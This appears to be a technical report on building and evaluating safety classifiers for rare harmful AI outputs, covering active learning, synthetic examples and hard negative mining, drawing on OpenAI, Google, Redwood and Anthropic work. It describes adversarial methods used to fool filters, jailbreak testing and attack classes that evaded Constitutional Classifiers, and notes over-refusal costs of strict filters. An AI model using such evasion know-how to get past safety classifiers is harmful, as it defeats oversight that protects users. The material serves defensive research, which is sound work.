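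The simulation also assumed that searchers find a random selection of positives, but real searchers find what they think to look for. In Attenberg and Provost's experience, fixed keyword filters are much more biased than human searchers because the filters are inflexible. They bias both the training data and the test data, so a failure mode whose outputs don't contain the keywords is missing from both, and testing can't reveal the gap.

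### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI combined several of these rules in 2022 to build its moderation classifier. Only 0.04% of sampled user prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats. The team trained a first version on public data and synthetic examples.

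In each round, the team drew a large random sample of production data and scored it with the latest classifier. They then selected examples in three parallel streams. The first was a random sample, the second was a random sample of everything above a set score in each category, and the third was the examples with scores closest to 0.5. The team merged the streams and used metadata to adjust the mixture, weighting each group by the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another got 10 times the weight.

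To test the method, they began with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 production samples and labelled about 2,000 of them. For comparison, they repeated the procedure but chose the samples to label at random.

| Category | Share in random samples | Share in selected samples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
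| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Threatening hate | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

About 40% of the samples chosen by active selection belonged to at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. Active selection also improved the classifier more in every category.

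The ratios for the rarest categories are uncertain. The 22.3 for threatening hate depends on about two examples, which is 0.03% of the 6,000 labels from three rounds of 2,000. The random samples also contained self-harm and threatening hate about twice as often as the sample of users' prompts did. With the lower rates, the ratios would be about 46 for self-harm and 39 for threatening hate. It is safer to conclude that selection multiplied the yield by between ten and several tens than to rely on any one figure.

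### Google's advertising filters

Developers can now start with a language model that can already apply a written definition. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, describe how Google uses one to find unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of its traffic. The model labels a large set of advertisements as clickbait or benign. The software then clusters each group separately and finds where clickbait clusters overlap benign ones. Within each overlap, it picks pairs of very similar advertisements with opposite labels for experts to judge. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the data, so the method combines uncertainty sampling with diversity.

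The team trained the model on some of the expert labels, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for five or six rounds. They compared the results with those from training on about 100,000 crowd-worker labels. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the experts. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model size | Task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 450 expert labels |
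|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | Easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters | Harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters | Harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The smaller model performed essentially no better than before, but it needed only a few hundred labels to match the old result. The larger model improved a lot but remained well below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. These experiments cut the number of labels by a factor of about 200 to 400. The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger models in production.

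The comparison changed both the selection rule and the labellers. Crowd workers agreed with the experts at only 0.59 and 0.41, so better labels may explain much of the gain. Krause and Chang report that the method reliably beats crowd labels only when the labellers' agreement is above 0.8. The test examples also came from the contested region between clusters, so the scores don't show how the models would do on ordinary traffic. The example developer should send borderline cases to the most reliable judges.

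Google has since used similarity to find advertisements that are offensive only in context. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a "Night Out Dress" shown to someone searching for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. They built a graph that links advertisements with similar images or landing pages. An algorithm spread the offensive label along these links from advertisements that people had labelled, and the team sampled borderline pairs of queries and advertisements around the advertisements it reached. They included advertisements that existing filters had rejected as well as those that users saw, so that the new model would also learn what the old filters caught.

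People labelled several thousand of these pairs to train a large model, which then labelled millions more to train a small, fast one. In a live test, the small model cut the number of offensive pairs shown by more than 80% without raising the false positive rate. These counts came from an automated grader. The team had also replaced the model and its training method, so the result doesn't show how much the graph contributed.

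### What twentyfold enrichment gives the example assistant

Suppose the developer's selection rule makes bad answers 20 times as common among the labelled answers as in traffic, roughly as OpenAI's did. With 10,000 labels and 20 failure modes, the yields are:

| Base rate | Share of labelled answers that are bad | Positives | Examples per mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% at most | 10,000 at most | 500 at most |
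| 0.1% | 2% | 200 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 2 | 0.1 |

At a base rate of 5%, twentyfold enrichment would require every selected answer to be bad, which no real rule achieves. The developer doesn't need it, since random labels already give 25 examples per mode. At 0.1%, selection raises the total from 10 positives to 200. That is about half the total needed for the planned 20 per mode, so a second budget of the same size would probably be enough. At 1 in 100,000, selection yields two positives, which are enough to start a similarity search but far too few to train on.

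A good grader can achieve more enrichment than this. If the judges label a random sample of what a classifier flags, the enrichment for a rare harm about equals the likelihood ratio, r/f, which is 180 for the grader in the earlier examples. OpenAI's figure was probably lower because its mixture deliberately included random and borderline examples.

To get 20 examples per mode at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer needs 400 positives, or 4% of the labelled answers. That requires an enrichment of 4,000, which at 90% recall means a false positive rate of about 0.02%. It also requires at least four or five days of traffic, because each day contains only 100 bad answers. The 400 would probably still be unevenly spread, with many examples of the modes the classifier already detects and few or none of the others.

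### Failures that score as harmless

A rule based on a classifier's scores can't be relied on to find a failure mode that the classifier scores as harmless. On the newsgroup posts, performance under Attenberg and Provost's active rules improved quickly and then stalled. The researchers tracked how the classifier ranked each positive and found whole groups that it kept scoring as confidently negative. The rules reached these groups only after selecting many uninformative examples.

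*Active Learning for Skewed Data Sets* shows how to shorten such stalls. Kazerouni, Zhao and colleagues (2020) generated 100,000 points in 300 clusters, 10 of them positive clusters, and removed positive points until they made up 0.5% of the data. Uncertainty sampling tends to stay near the first positive cluster it finds. When the researchers picked about half the points by uncertainty and half from regions with few labels, fewer than 2,000 labels worked as well as 14,000 picked by uncertainty alone. The advantage was smaller on images of handwritten digits, and it disappeared on the generated data when the classes were balanced.

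That experiment was unusually well suited to exploration, because one cluster in 30 was positive but only one point in 200 was. In an assistant's traffic, the unexplored regions are almost entirely odd but acceptable answers. Coleman and colleagues tried a rule that selected only for coverage, and it never beat random sampling.

A biased starting set makes the problem worse. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) tests eight selection strategies on classes that make up about 1% of the data. In one of its tasks, the starting examples of hate speech target only Muslims, and the strategies have to find hate speech against other religions.

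The standard remedy is to permanently reserve part of every batch for answers chosen at random from the whole pool. Kazerouni and colleagues found that the share given to exploration made a large difference, but they chose it by trying many values, which may not be practical in a real project. A tenth of the labels, or 1,000 out of 10,000, is a reasonable start. The developer can also use these randomly chosen answers as a small unbiased sample for checking the base rate.

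How much protection random labels give depends on the base rate. Suppose the classifier completely misses a failure mode that accounts for 10% of the bad answers. If the base rate is 5%, 1,000 random labels will contain about five examples of it. If the base rate is 0.1%, the failure mode occurs in 1 answer in 10,000, and the developer would need about 30,000 random labels for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the base rate is 1 in 100,000, the developer would need about 3 million.

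For the rarer harms, the developer therefore needs sources that don't depend on the classifier. Attenberg and Provost mention an advertiser who complained about particular pages, which then became training data. They also suggest directing human searchers away from cases the model already recognises. A single find can be very useful, because the developer can use it to search the pool for similar answers.

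### Recording how each answer was selected

After selection, the labelled set no longer resembles traffic. To undo this, the developer needs the probability π(x) that each labelled answer x had of being selected. The number of bad answers in the pool can then be estimated as

Σ bad(x) / π(x)

where the sum runs over the labelled answers and bad(x) is 1 or 0, as in importance sampling. An answer with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 answers.

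At a base rate of 0.1%, the earlier keyword screen flags 100,000 answers as suspicious, including 8,000 of the day's 10,000 bad ones. The judges label 9,000 answers chosen at random from the suspicious ones and 1,000 from the whole pool. A suspicious answer has about a 9% chance of being selected, so each one labeled counts as 11.1 answers, while any other answer has a 0.01% chance and counts as 10,000.

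The judges find about 721 bad answers among the suspicious ones, which is 7.2% of all their labels and 72 times the true base rate. Weighting these gives an estimate of 8,000 bad answers. The other 2,000 usually go undetected, because the random share contains one of them only 18% of the time. When it does, the estimate rises to about 18,000. The estimates are right on average, but a developer should pool many batches before relying on them.

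Mussmann and colleagues used the same principle to count false positives among 8.5 billion test pairs. They counted errors among the pairs most likely to cause them and estimated the rest from a random sample.

Weighting can't correct for answers that had no chance of selection. A rule that always takes the 2,000 highest-scoring answers excludes all the others. The random share prevents this by giving every answer some chance. The developer can also draw at random within bands of scores, as OpenAI did above its score cutoff, instead of always taking the highest scores.

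The developer should save these probabilities when choosing each batch, because retraining changes the scores and makes them hard to reconstruct. For every label, the record should include the pool and its size, the version of the classifier, the answer's score, and its chance of selection in each stream. If the streams select independently with probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on, the combined probability is

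π = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

Any later adjustment to the mixture, such as OpenAI's weighting by metadata, changes the probability too. The developer should also record answers that the judges skipped or couldn't decide on, since leaving them out without a record would bias the estimate.

Training can use the same weights, but in the keyword example one label from outside the suspicious group would count about 900 times as much as one from inside it. A few labels from outside the group would then dominate what the classifier learns, so it is often better to train without the weights and correct the scores afterwards.

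## Producing examples of harms the model rarely shows

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the developer of the example assistant still needs 400 positives to train on. When traffic can't supply them, or the harm is too serious to wait for real cases, the developer has to create them. A filter learns from text and labels, so the bad answers in its training data don't have to come from the assistant.

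| Source | Cost | What it covers | How its labels go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write failures | High, up to most of an hour each | Whatever the writers think of | Many examples are borderline, and judges disagree about them |
| A model searches for failures | Low per attempt, but people must check each find | Weak points of the current filter, often the same one repeatedly | The "failure" is acceptable text that the filter was right to pass |
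| A model paraphrases known failures | Low to write, moderate to check | Variants of known failure modes | The harm disappears in the rewriting |
| A model writes text from a policy | Low once the policy exists | The categories that the policy names | The text isn't what the prompt asked for |

### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research's injury classifier is the best-documented attempt to make a filter reliable by training it on deliberately written failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences of fan fiction and had it write a fourth. The fourth sentence failed if it introduced illness, death, or an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A classifier scored each sentence, and when the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and drew another. The team chose injuries because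 contractors without special training could recognise them.

Only 2.4% of the model's unselected sentences introduced an injury. To find more, the team searched the stories for passages where an injury was likely, using rules of thumb such as looking for the word "sliced" near a weapon and away from food. They had the model write a new ending for each passage, and people labelled the results. This produced 166,210 labelled snippets for the first classifier, of which about 16,600 (10%) were injurious.

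The team then ran three rounds of adversarial data collection, in which people or models try to produce text that the classifier gets wrong. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored below 5%. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased their snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted. In the third, contractors rewrote existing injurious snippets with an editing tool that suggested wording changes.

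| Round | Snippets for training | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| People writing unaided | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3 | 12,514 | 21% |
| People with the editing tool | 4,904 | 62% |

Contractors could submit a snippet only if they believed it contained an injury, yet fewer than half of the snippets they wrote unaided were labelled injurious. Paraphrases were labelled injurious even less often. Paraphrasing still turned about 690 injurious snippets into about 2,600 because, as Ziegler told Filan, people can check a paraphrase much faster than they can write a new example. On the test data, two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets and 10.2% of adversarial ones. A developer who makes examples this way should therefore plan to get a second or third opinion on each.

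After all three rounds, the classifier was harder to fool. Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. At 20 to 44 minutes each, 400 examples would take between 130 and 300 hours. To find 400 by labelling random answers at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, judges would have to read 40 million answers, which would take 1.3 million hours at two minutes each. Examples of poison instructions would need expert writers, but paying them would still cost far less than labelling that many answers.

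Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary text. Ziegler and colleagues tested four classifiers on 100,033 unselected snippets containing 2,447 injuries. One classifier was from before the three rounds of adversarial training, and the other three were from after each round. Each missed two or three injuries. All four had the same number of training examples, because the team removed ordinary snippets to make room for adversarial ones.

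### A very strict threshold

These low miss counts depended on the threshold. The team had people compare filtered and unfiltered text, then chose the lowest threshold that had little effect on quality. The resulting filter rejected any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. At that setting it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets, and fewer than one in ten of its rejections were correct. People still preferred the filtered text about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

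With this threshold, the first classifier alone reduced the estimated share of injurious sentences from 2.4% to about 0.003%. The last classifier reached about 0.002%, but the uncertainty in both figures is much larger than the difference between them. Nearly all the measured improvement in reliability on ordinary text therefore came from the enriched data and the strict threshold, before anyone wrote an adversarial example.

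A filter can be this strict when a story could continue in many equally good ways, because the model can replace a rejected sentence by sampling another. Ziegler told Filan that he would expect a greater loss from strict filtering on tasks that require a particular result. A filter with a 25% false positive rate would reject 2.5 million acceptable answers a day from the example assistant. If a user asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the filter might reject every correct answer.

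### Why the ordinary and adversarial results diverged

Ordinary text left almost no room for improvement, or at least none that the test could measure. With two misses among 2,447 injuries, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.01% to 0.3%, so even a large improvement could go unnoticed. But small counts can't be the full explanation, because the classifiers still performed about equally when Ziegler and colleagues compared them at higher thresholds, where all of them missed many more injuries.

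A more important reason is that the adversarial snippets were unlike ordinary ones. The contractors had to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote about injuries indirectly. In one snippet, a character in the afterlife sees her father smiling at her, which implies that he has died. Learning to catch such cases does little to improve detection of a plainly described stabbing.

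The classifier also learned less from these snippets than the longer attack times suggest. In a later check, Redwood found that the classifier scored more than 99% of held-out snippets from the editing tool below 50%. Training had apparently raised many scores just enough to pass the 0.2% threshold. The team suspected that much of the gain came from recognising telltale signs of the attacks, which wouldn't help the classifier detect injuries without those signs.

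Redwood later said its first announcement of the results had been too positive, and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. It had aimed to build a filter that, as far as anyone could tell, never let an injury through. After the paper came out, one of the researchers used the tool for about 40 minutes to write a description of a plainly violent death that the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of being injurious. Redwood didn't conclude that adversarial training can't work, because its own choices could explain the weak results. The classifier was small, and the team had updated it only once while collecting examples with the tool.

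Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" and that the contractors had relied on a handful of strategies. He also wished the team had trained the classifier on a wide definition of injury and tested it on a narrower one. Borderline cases would then have provided a safety margin, but in the project they counted as failures. A developer can easily adopt this approach when writing its labelling instructions.

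### Writing examples from a policy

A language model can quickly write thousands of bad answers when told what to write. Markov and colleagues used this approach for OpenAI's moderation classifier. For categories such as self-harm, where they had found little public data, they prompted GPT-3 for examples with a template filled with random details about the narrator, the time and the type of text. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, they showed GPT-3 real examples, asked for similar ones, and had people label the results. They report a clear improvement from these examples.

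They also used synthetic text to correct a specific mistake. Early versions of the classifier flagged harmless phrases that merely named a racial group. The team wrote sentence templates and completed them either with a group of people or with an object, so that the same insult was hateful in one version and harmless in the other. Adding 69,000 curated examples raised average precision on hate from 0.417 to 0.551. The results elsewhere were uneven:

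| Category | 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples added | With 60,000 labelled production examples also added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples barely improved the classifier on self-harm and made it worse on graphic violence. Real examples from production helped much more in all four categories. The team didn't report results for a classifier trained on production data without the synthetic examples, so we can't tell from the table whether the synthetic ones were still useful once production data was added.

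A large synthetic dataset didn't make up for its poor labels. Markov and colleagues generated a set twice the size of their labelled data and labelled most of it by what the prompt had requested, without checking the output. Adding it made the classifier worse. They suspect the noisy labels did more harm because they already had many good ones, whereas earlier studies that found a benefit had started with few or none. A developer with no positive examples might still gain from rough synthetic data, and should replace it as better examples arrive.

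### How Constitutional Classifiers build their data

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues built filters for Anthropic's Claude without collecting any bad outputs from users. They started with a "constitution", a set of written rules describing harmful and harmless content. In the rules on chemical weapons, for example, acquiring restricted chemicals is listed as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

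The team used a model without safety training because an ordinary assistant would refuse. It wrote requests covering every category, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed the remaining refusals. The team then made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and disguising requests in known ways. Finally, they added harmless conversations collected from contractors and trained the classifiers on the whole set. When the team found a gap, they could add a rule and generate new data without waiting for real cases.

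At a fixed false positive rate, recall rose with the amount of training data and generally with the number of ways the team varied it. Larger classifiers also did better. The benefit of more data seems to contradict OpenAI's experience, but OpenAI's large set came from a much weaker model and was not checked before training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues say that filtering out refusals and off-topic text is crucial.

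The system blocked about 95% of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% for Claude without the classifiers. The test included 5,681 attempts using methods absent from the training data. On 5,000 random conversations from real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At that rate, the example assistant would make 38,000 extra refusals a day for a harm that occurs 100 times a day.

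People also attacked an earlier prototype for more than 3,000 hours, and none got detailed answers to all ten of the team's test questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result doesn't show that the practical version was equally robust. Cunningham and colleagues later found two classes of attack that the 2025 design missed. Their successor to it, still trained on synthetic text from written rules, withstood 1,700 hours of attacks while flagging far less traffic. Written rules can therefore produce a strong filter, but they didn't cover every way of getting around it.

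### Keeping synthetic labels honest

*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) warns that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples will follow its own training about what is unsafe, regardless of the developer's policy. The resulting examples are often harmless but labelled unsafe, and a model trained on them learns to refuse too much. Many models' licences also forbid using their outputs to train other models, so the developer may not be free to use the model that writes the best examples.

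*BARRED* (2026) trains filters from only a policy and a few unlabelled examples. The two main difficulties it identifies are that generated examples tend to cover only part of the range of real cases and that their labels are often wrong. To catch labelling errors, it has models debate whether each label is right. *RePolicy* (2026) generates complete records of AI agents at work, both safe and unsafe, then removes near-duplicates and records with unsupported labels or impossible sequences of actions.

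Models can do most of this checking, but a checker that misreads the policy in the same way as the writer will approve the writer's mistakes. The developer should therefore have trusted judges label a random sample from each category. If they reject 5 of 100 supposed positives, the category is probably usable, but if they reject 50, the developer needs to rewrite the prompt or have people check every example.

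### Letting a model search for failures

A model writing from a policy may produce thousands of examples that the filter already handles. An automated search instead targets examples the filter gets wrong. Redwood tried this by rewarding a language model for writing snippets on which two classifiers disagreed. Many of the disagreements were false alarms by one classifier rather than injuries it had missed. The model also kept producing similar text.

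Any such search needs something other than the filter to decide what counts as a failure. Ziegler told Filan that if another model could reliably recognise the injuries, Redwood should have used that model as its classifier. He also doubted that a model could learn to fool a classifier reliably if both started with the same knowledge. Filan replied that people would still label whatever the search found, which would add new information. Ziegler agreed that a search could then be useful for exploration. It seems right to use the search to find candidates and have people decide which are failures.

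Evidence from 2025 is mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had a model invent new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and the results improved their prototype. They left this data out of the later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories and confused the classifier. They now recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to guide the search for hard examples, and treats all labels on its generated data as weak until someone has cleaned them.

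Envelope sampling is also an automated search, with the advantage that it looks for failures that the developer's own model is likely to develop.

### How produced failures differ from natural ones

The main objection to all these methods is that a filter can learn to catch deliberately produced failures without learning to catch natural ones. If one language model writes all the positives and all the negatives come from real traffic, the classifier can separate them perfectly by recognising the model's style, and it may learn nothing about the harm. The same model should therefore write acceptable examples too, as in Constitutional Classifiers.

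Examples written by people also follow patterns. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised experiment in which crowd workers wrote either ordinary questions about short passages or questions meant to make a model answer wrongly. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests, but worse on a varied set of 12 ordinary ones.

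Keeping only the successful attacks seems to have caused much of the damage. On the original question set, one model gave exactly the right answer 51.0% of the time after training on ordinary questions, and 41.4% after training on questions that had fooled a model. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on a random sample of all the attempts, including those that had failed, it scored 50.6%. Two other models showed the same pattern, though the random sample lowered their scores somewhat more. A developer should therefore keep the bad answers that its filter caught during such an exercise, as well as those it missed.

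Repeating the process can reverse the result. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, collected 20 rounds of examples for a task in which a model judges whether a statement follows from a passage. They retrained the model after each round, so writers had to keep finding new weaknesses. Models trained on ordinary data were more accurate for the first four rounds. By the twentieth, models trained on adversarial data made 26% fewer errors on a test that experts wrote without trying to fool any model. The adversarial examples were also more varied.

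Wallace and colleagues used only ten passages, with 1,100 attempts on each, so their writers could explore the possibilities more thoroughly than usual. A harm with 20 failure modes, spread across all the topics an assistant covers, might need far more rounds. Still, the result helps explain why earlier experiments found so little benefit, since Kaushik and colleagues had run only one round and Redwood three. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) also ran three rounds, on a classifier for offensive language. The adversarially trained versions resisted attacks better and did about as well on ordinary text, though the third round brought no further gain.

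Another reply is that produced examples can supplement natural ones even when they can't replace them. In *WorkIng* (2026), driving models trained only on simulated roadworks did badly on real ones, with collision rates of 5.5% to 7%, but adding the simulated scenes to real training data cut collisions by 18% to 45% compared with real data alone. In OpenAI's results for hate, each kind of data also helped.

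For the rarest harms, there may be no natural examples to add, so classifiers may have to be trained on synthetic ones alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained small classifiers this way and tested them on other datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best classifier caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model it was compared with caught 55%. The classifier is useful as a first screen, but it would miss more than half the cases.

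### Testing whether the training transfers

The weakest test uses produced examples from the same source as the training data, because the filter may recognise the source. A better test holds out whole categories. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a filter that takes a policy as input along with the text to be judged, set aside 20 categories before generating any training data, so no description of them could enter the training set. This tests whether the filter can handle a new category, but the test examples may still share the style of the training data.

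The developer needs natural examples to measure how differently the filter performs on natural and produced ones, so it should keep the few it has for testing. Suppose the filter catches 95% of held-out produced examples but only 20 of 30 natural ones. The 95% confidence interval for recall on natural examples is 47% to 83%, so even 30 cases are enough to show that recall on produced examples is an overestimate. The developer should then read the ten misses and write new examples that share whatever they have in common.

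Each of Redwood's classifiers missed every example in the adversarial test set collected against it, because the tool accepted only examples that the classifier missed. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that such sets may not compare models fairly. To compare two filters, the developer should use examples written without reference to either.

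The developer of the example assistant could use 2,000 of its 10,000 labels to check generated answers, about 100 for each of the 20 failure modes. About 5,100 more would cover a day's flags from the grader with a 0.05% false positive rate, including about 90 natural positives for testing. User reports can add failures that the grader misses. Before release, when there is no traffic to search, the best substitute is a test set written by experts who haven't seen the generated examples, since they are less likely to repeat the generator's habits or omissions.

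## Finding harmless outputs that look harmful

A filter trained on 400 well-made positives can still raise mostly false alarms. That depends on how it scores acceptable answers, and the rarer the harm, the fewer of them it can afford to flag. If P is the precision the developer wants, solving the formula for precision gives the highest false positive rate the filter can have:

f = r × p/(1 − p) × (1 − P)/P

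With recall r at 90%, the limits are:

| Base rate | For 10% precision | For 50% precision | For 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 4.7% | 0.53% |
| 0.1% | 0.81% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0081% | 0.0009% | 0.0001% |

Suppose the developer wants half of the filter's flags to be correct and trains it on 10,000 acceptable answers chosen at random. A filter that just met this target would flag about 474 of them at a base rate of 5%, 9 at 0.1%, and 0.09 at 1 in 100,000. These hard negatives determine the filter's precision. Almost any filter would pass the rest, such as answers about recipes and spreadsheets. At the lowest base rate, the developer would need about 11 samples of 10,000 to expect one useful negative.

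### Hard negative mining

The standard remedy is to let the filter find its own false alarms:

1. Train the filter on the positives and a random sample of negatives.
2. Run it over a large pool of answers that is known to be mostly harmless.
3. Take the highest-scoring answers that aren't already in the training set, and remove near-duplicates.
4. Have the judges label them.
5. Add the acceptable ones to the training set as negatives and the bad ones as positives.
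6. Retrain, and repeat with a fresh pool until new false alarms become scarce.

This is the highest-score rule from active learning, but the developer now wants the false alarms as well as the positives. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the example filter flags about 100,000 acceptable answers a day and 90 bad ones. If the judges label a random sample of 10,000 flagged answers, they get about 9,990 hard negatives and 9 positives. In 10,000 answers from ordinary traffic, the filter would wrongly flag only about 100.

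The pool must be fresh each round because the filter has already trained on its worst mistakes in the old one. It must also grow as the filter improves. At a false positive rate of 0.0009%, a million answers contain only nine false positives, too few to tell whether another round helped.

### From face detection to neural networks

*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the method to Sung and Poggio's work on face detection in the mid-1990s. Such a detector examines every small window of a picture, and hardly any window contains a face. All the others are valid negatives, which is far too many to train on. Sung and Poggio started with a small set of negatives, ran the detector on random pictures, and added the windows it wrongly classified as faces. Later object detectors examined up to 100,000 background windows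 for every object, the same imbalance as the example assistant's rarest harm.

In 2010, Felzenszwalb and colleagues proved that one version of the method can ignore the easy examples without producing a worse classifier. They used support vector machines, classifiers whose training loss is zero on any example they classify correctly by a wide enough margin. Their algorithm trains on a small working set, drops examples that have become easy, adds hard ones from the full data, and stops when no hard examples remain outside the working set. The omitted examples then add nothing to the classifier's loss. No other classifier has a lower loss on the working set, and the omitted examples could only add to that loss, so the classifier is also the best one for the full data.

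Neural networks don't have this guarantee, because their usual loss never reaches exactly zero and training may not find the best solution. They also learn through hundreds of thousands of small updates, so stopping to search a large pool slows training down. Shrivastava and colleagues avoided this slowdown by searching within each update, which uses two pictures containing about 4,000 candidate regions. Their network scores all the regions, removes near-duplicates, and learns only from the 128 with the highest loss. The usual rule favoured background regions that partly overlapped an object, so it missed some infrequent but difficult background. With a smaller network, the new method raised mean average precision on a standard test by 2.4 points over that rule.

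People had marked the objects in these picture collections, so researchers could treat everything else as a negative, but nobody has marked all the bad answers in an assistant's traffic.

### Mined negatives that are really positives

The main danger of mining is that some of the supposed negatives are bad answers that nobody has labelled. A developer who skips the judges and treats the whole pool as harmless will train the filter to pass those bad answers. Higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, because even a weak filter gives high scores to a larger share of bad answers than of acceptable ones.

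Suppose the example filter's flags fall into three bands. The lowest contains 0.9% of all acceptable answers and 20% of all bad ones, the middle band 0.09% and 30%, and the highest 0.01% and 40%. Together these give the filter's false positive rate of 1% and its recall of 90%. The share of answers in each band that are bad is then:

| Score | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1 in 100,000 |
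|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Lowest flagged band | 54% | 2.2% | 0.02% |
| Middle band | 95% | 25% | 0.3% |
| Highest band | 99.5% | 80% | 3.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, four-fifths of the "negatives" in the highest band would actually be bad answers. At 1 in 100,000, nearly all of them would be true negatives, but the 40 bad answers among them would be 40% of all the bad answers the filter should catch that day.

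Researchers who train search engines have studied this problem most closely. They train on a query, a passage that answers it, and "negatives", which are passages that a search ranked highly but nobody marked as relevant. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a cheap language model look for negatives that did answer the query, then had a better model recheck what it found. In MS MARCO, a large public dataset, 56% of queries had at least one such negative according to the paper's text, or 67% according to the counts in its table. In the cleanest dataset they corrected, about 3% did. The error rate per passage was much lower, because each MS MARCO query came with 25 negatives and most affected queries across the datasets had only one wrong.

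They then compared three ways to correct the data. The scores below measure how well one search model ranked results on 16 test sets, seven of which were unlike its training data.

| Treatment | All 16 test sets | The seven unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the errors in | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Delete every affected query | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Delete only the wrong negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 |
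| Relabel the wrong negatives as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling worked best, and it should matter even more to a developer with few positives. The better model's verdicts also matched people's more closely on 670 pairs that people checked.

It takes less work to discard negatives that score suspiciously high. *ARHN* (2026) lists this among several approaches used in search, along with training methods that give less weight to doubtful labels. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, describes rescoring mined passages with a slower, more accurate model and removing those likely to be mislabeled. In one of its comparisons, dealing with wrong negatives raised a retrieval score from 81.9 to 84.1.

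Discarding the highest-scoring examples works better for search than for a filter for a rare harm. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the filter can wrongly flag only about 90 answers a day if half of its flags are to be right. The 1,000 acceptable answers in the highest-scoring band are its most useful training examples, and without them it would still wrongly flag too many answers.

The judges should therefore check a batch when it is likely to contain many bad answers relative to the number of positives in the training set. The example developer has 400 positives. At the lowest base rate, 5,000 answers from the lowest flagged band would contain about one bad answer, so checking them would waste half the label budget. Checking all of the roughly 1,040 answers in the highest band would take a tenth of the budget, prevent 40 wrong labels and add 40 natural positives. At a base rate of 0.1%,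 even 5,000 answers from the lowest band would contain about 109 bad ones, more than a quarter of the number of positives. In that case, a grader could read the batch first and pass only the doubtful cases to the judges.

Judges also miss errors. To find them, Markov and colleagues on OpenAI's moderation team periodically split their training data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to score the half it wasn't trained on. They audited a random sample of the examples where the model's output didn't match the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the mismatched examples.

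### Contrasting pairs

Mining finds the filter's mistakes but not their causes. A filter may flag an answer because of one word, which the developer can test by changing only that word. During internal testing, Markov and colleagues found that their classifier gave high scores for hate and violence to sentences containing words such as "black". It should flag "I hate black people!" but not "I hate black cats!". Their sentence templates helped with such errors, because a classifier can tell the sentences in a matched pair apart only by learning what makes one of them hateful.

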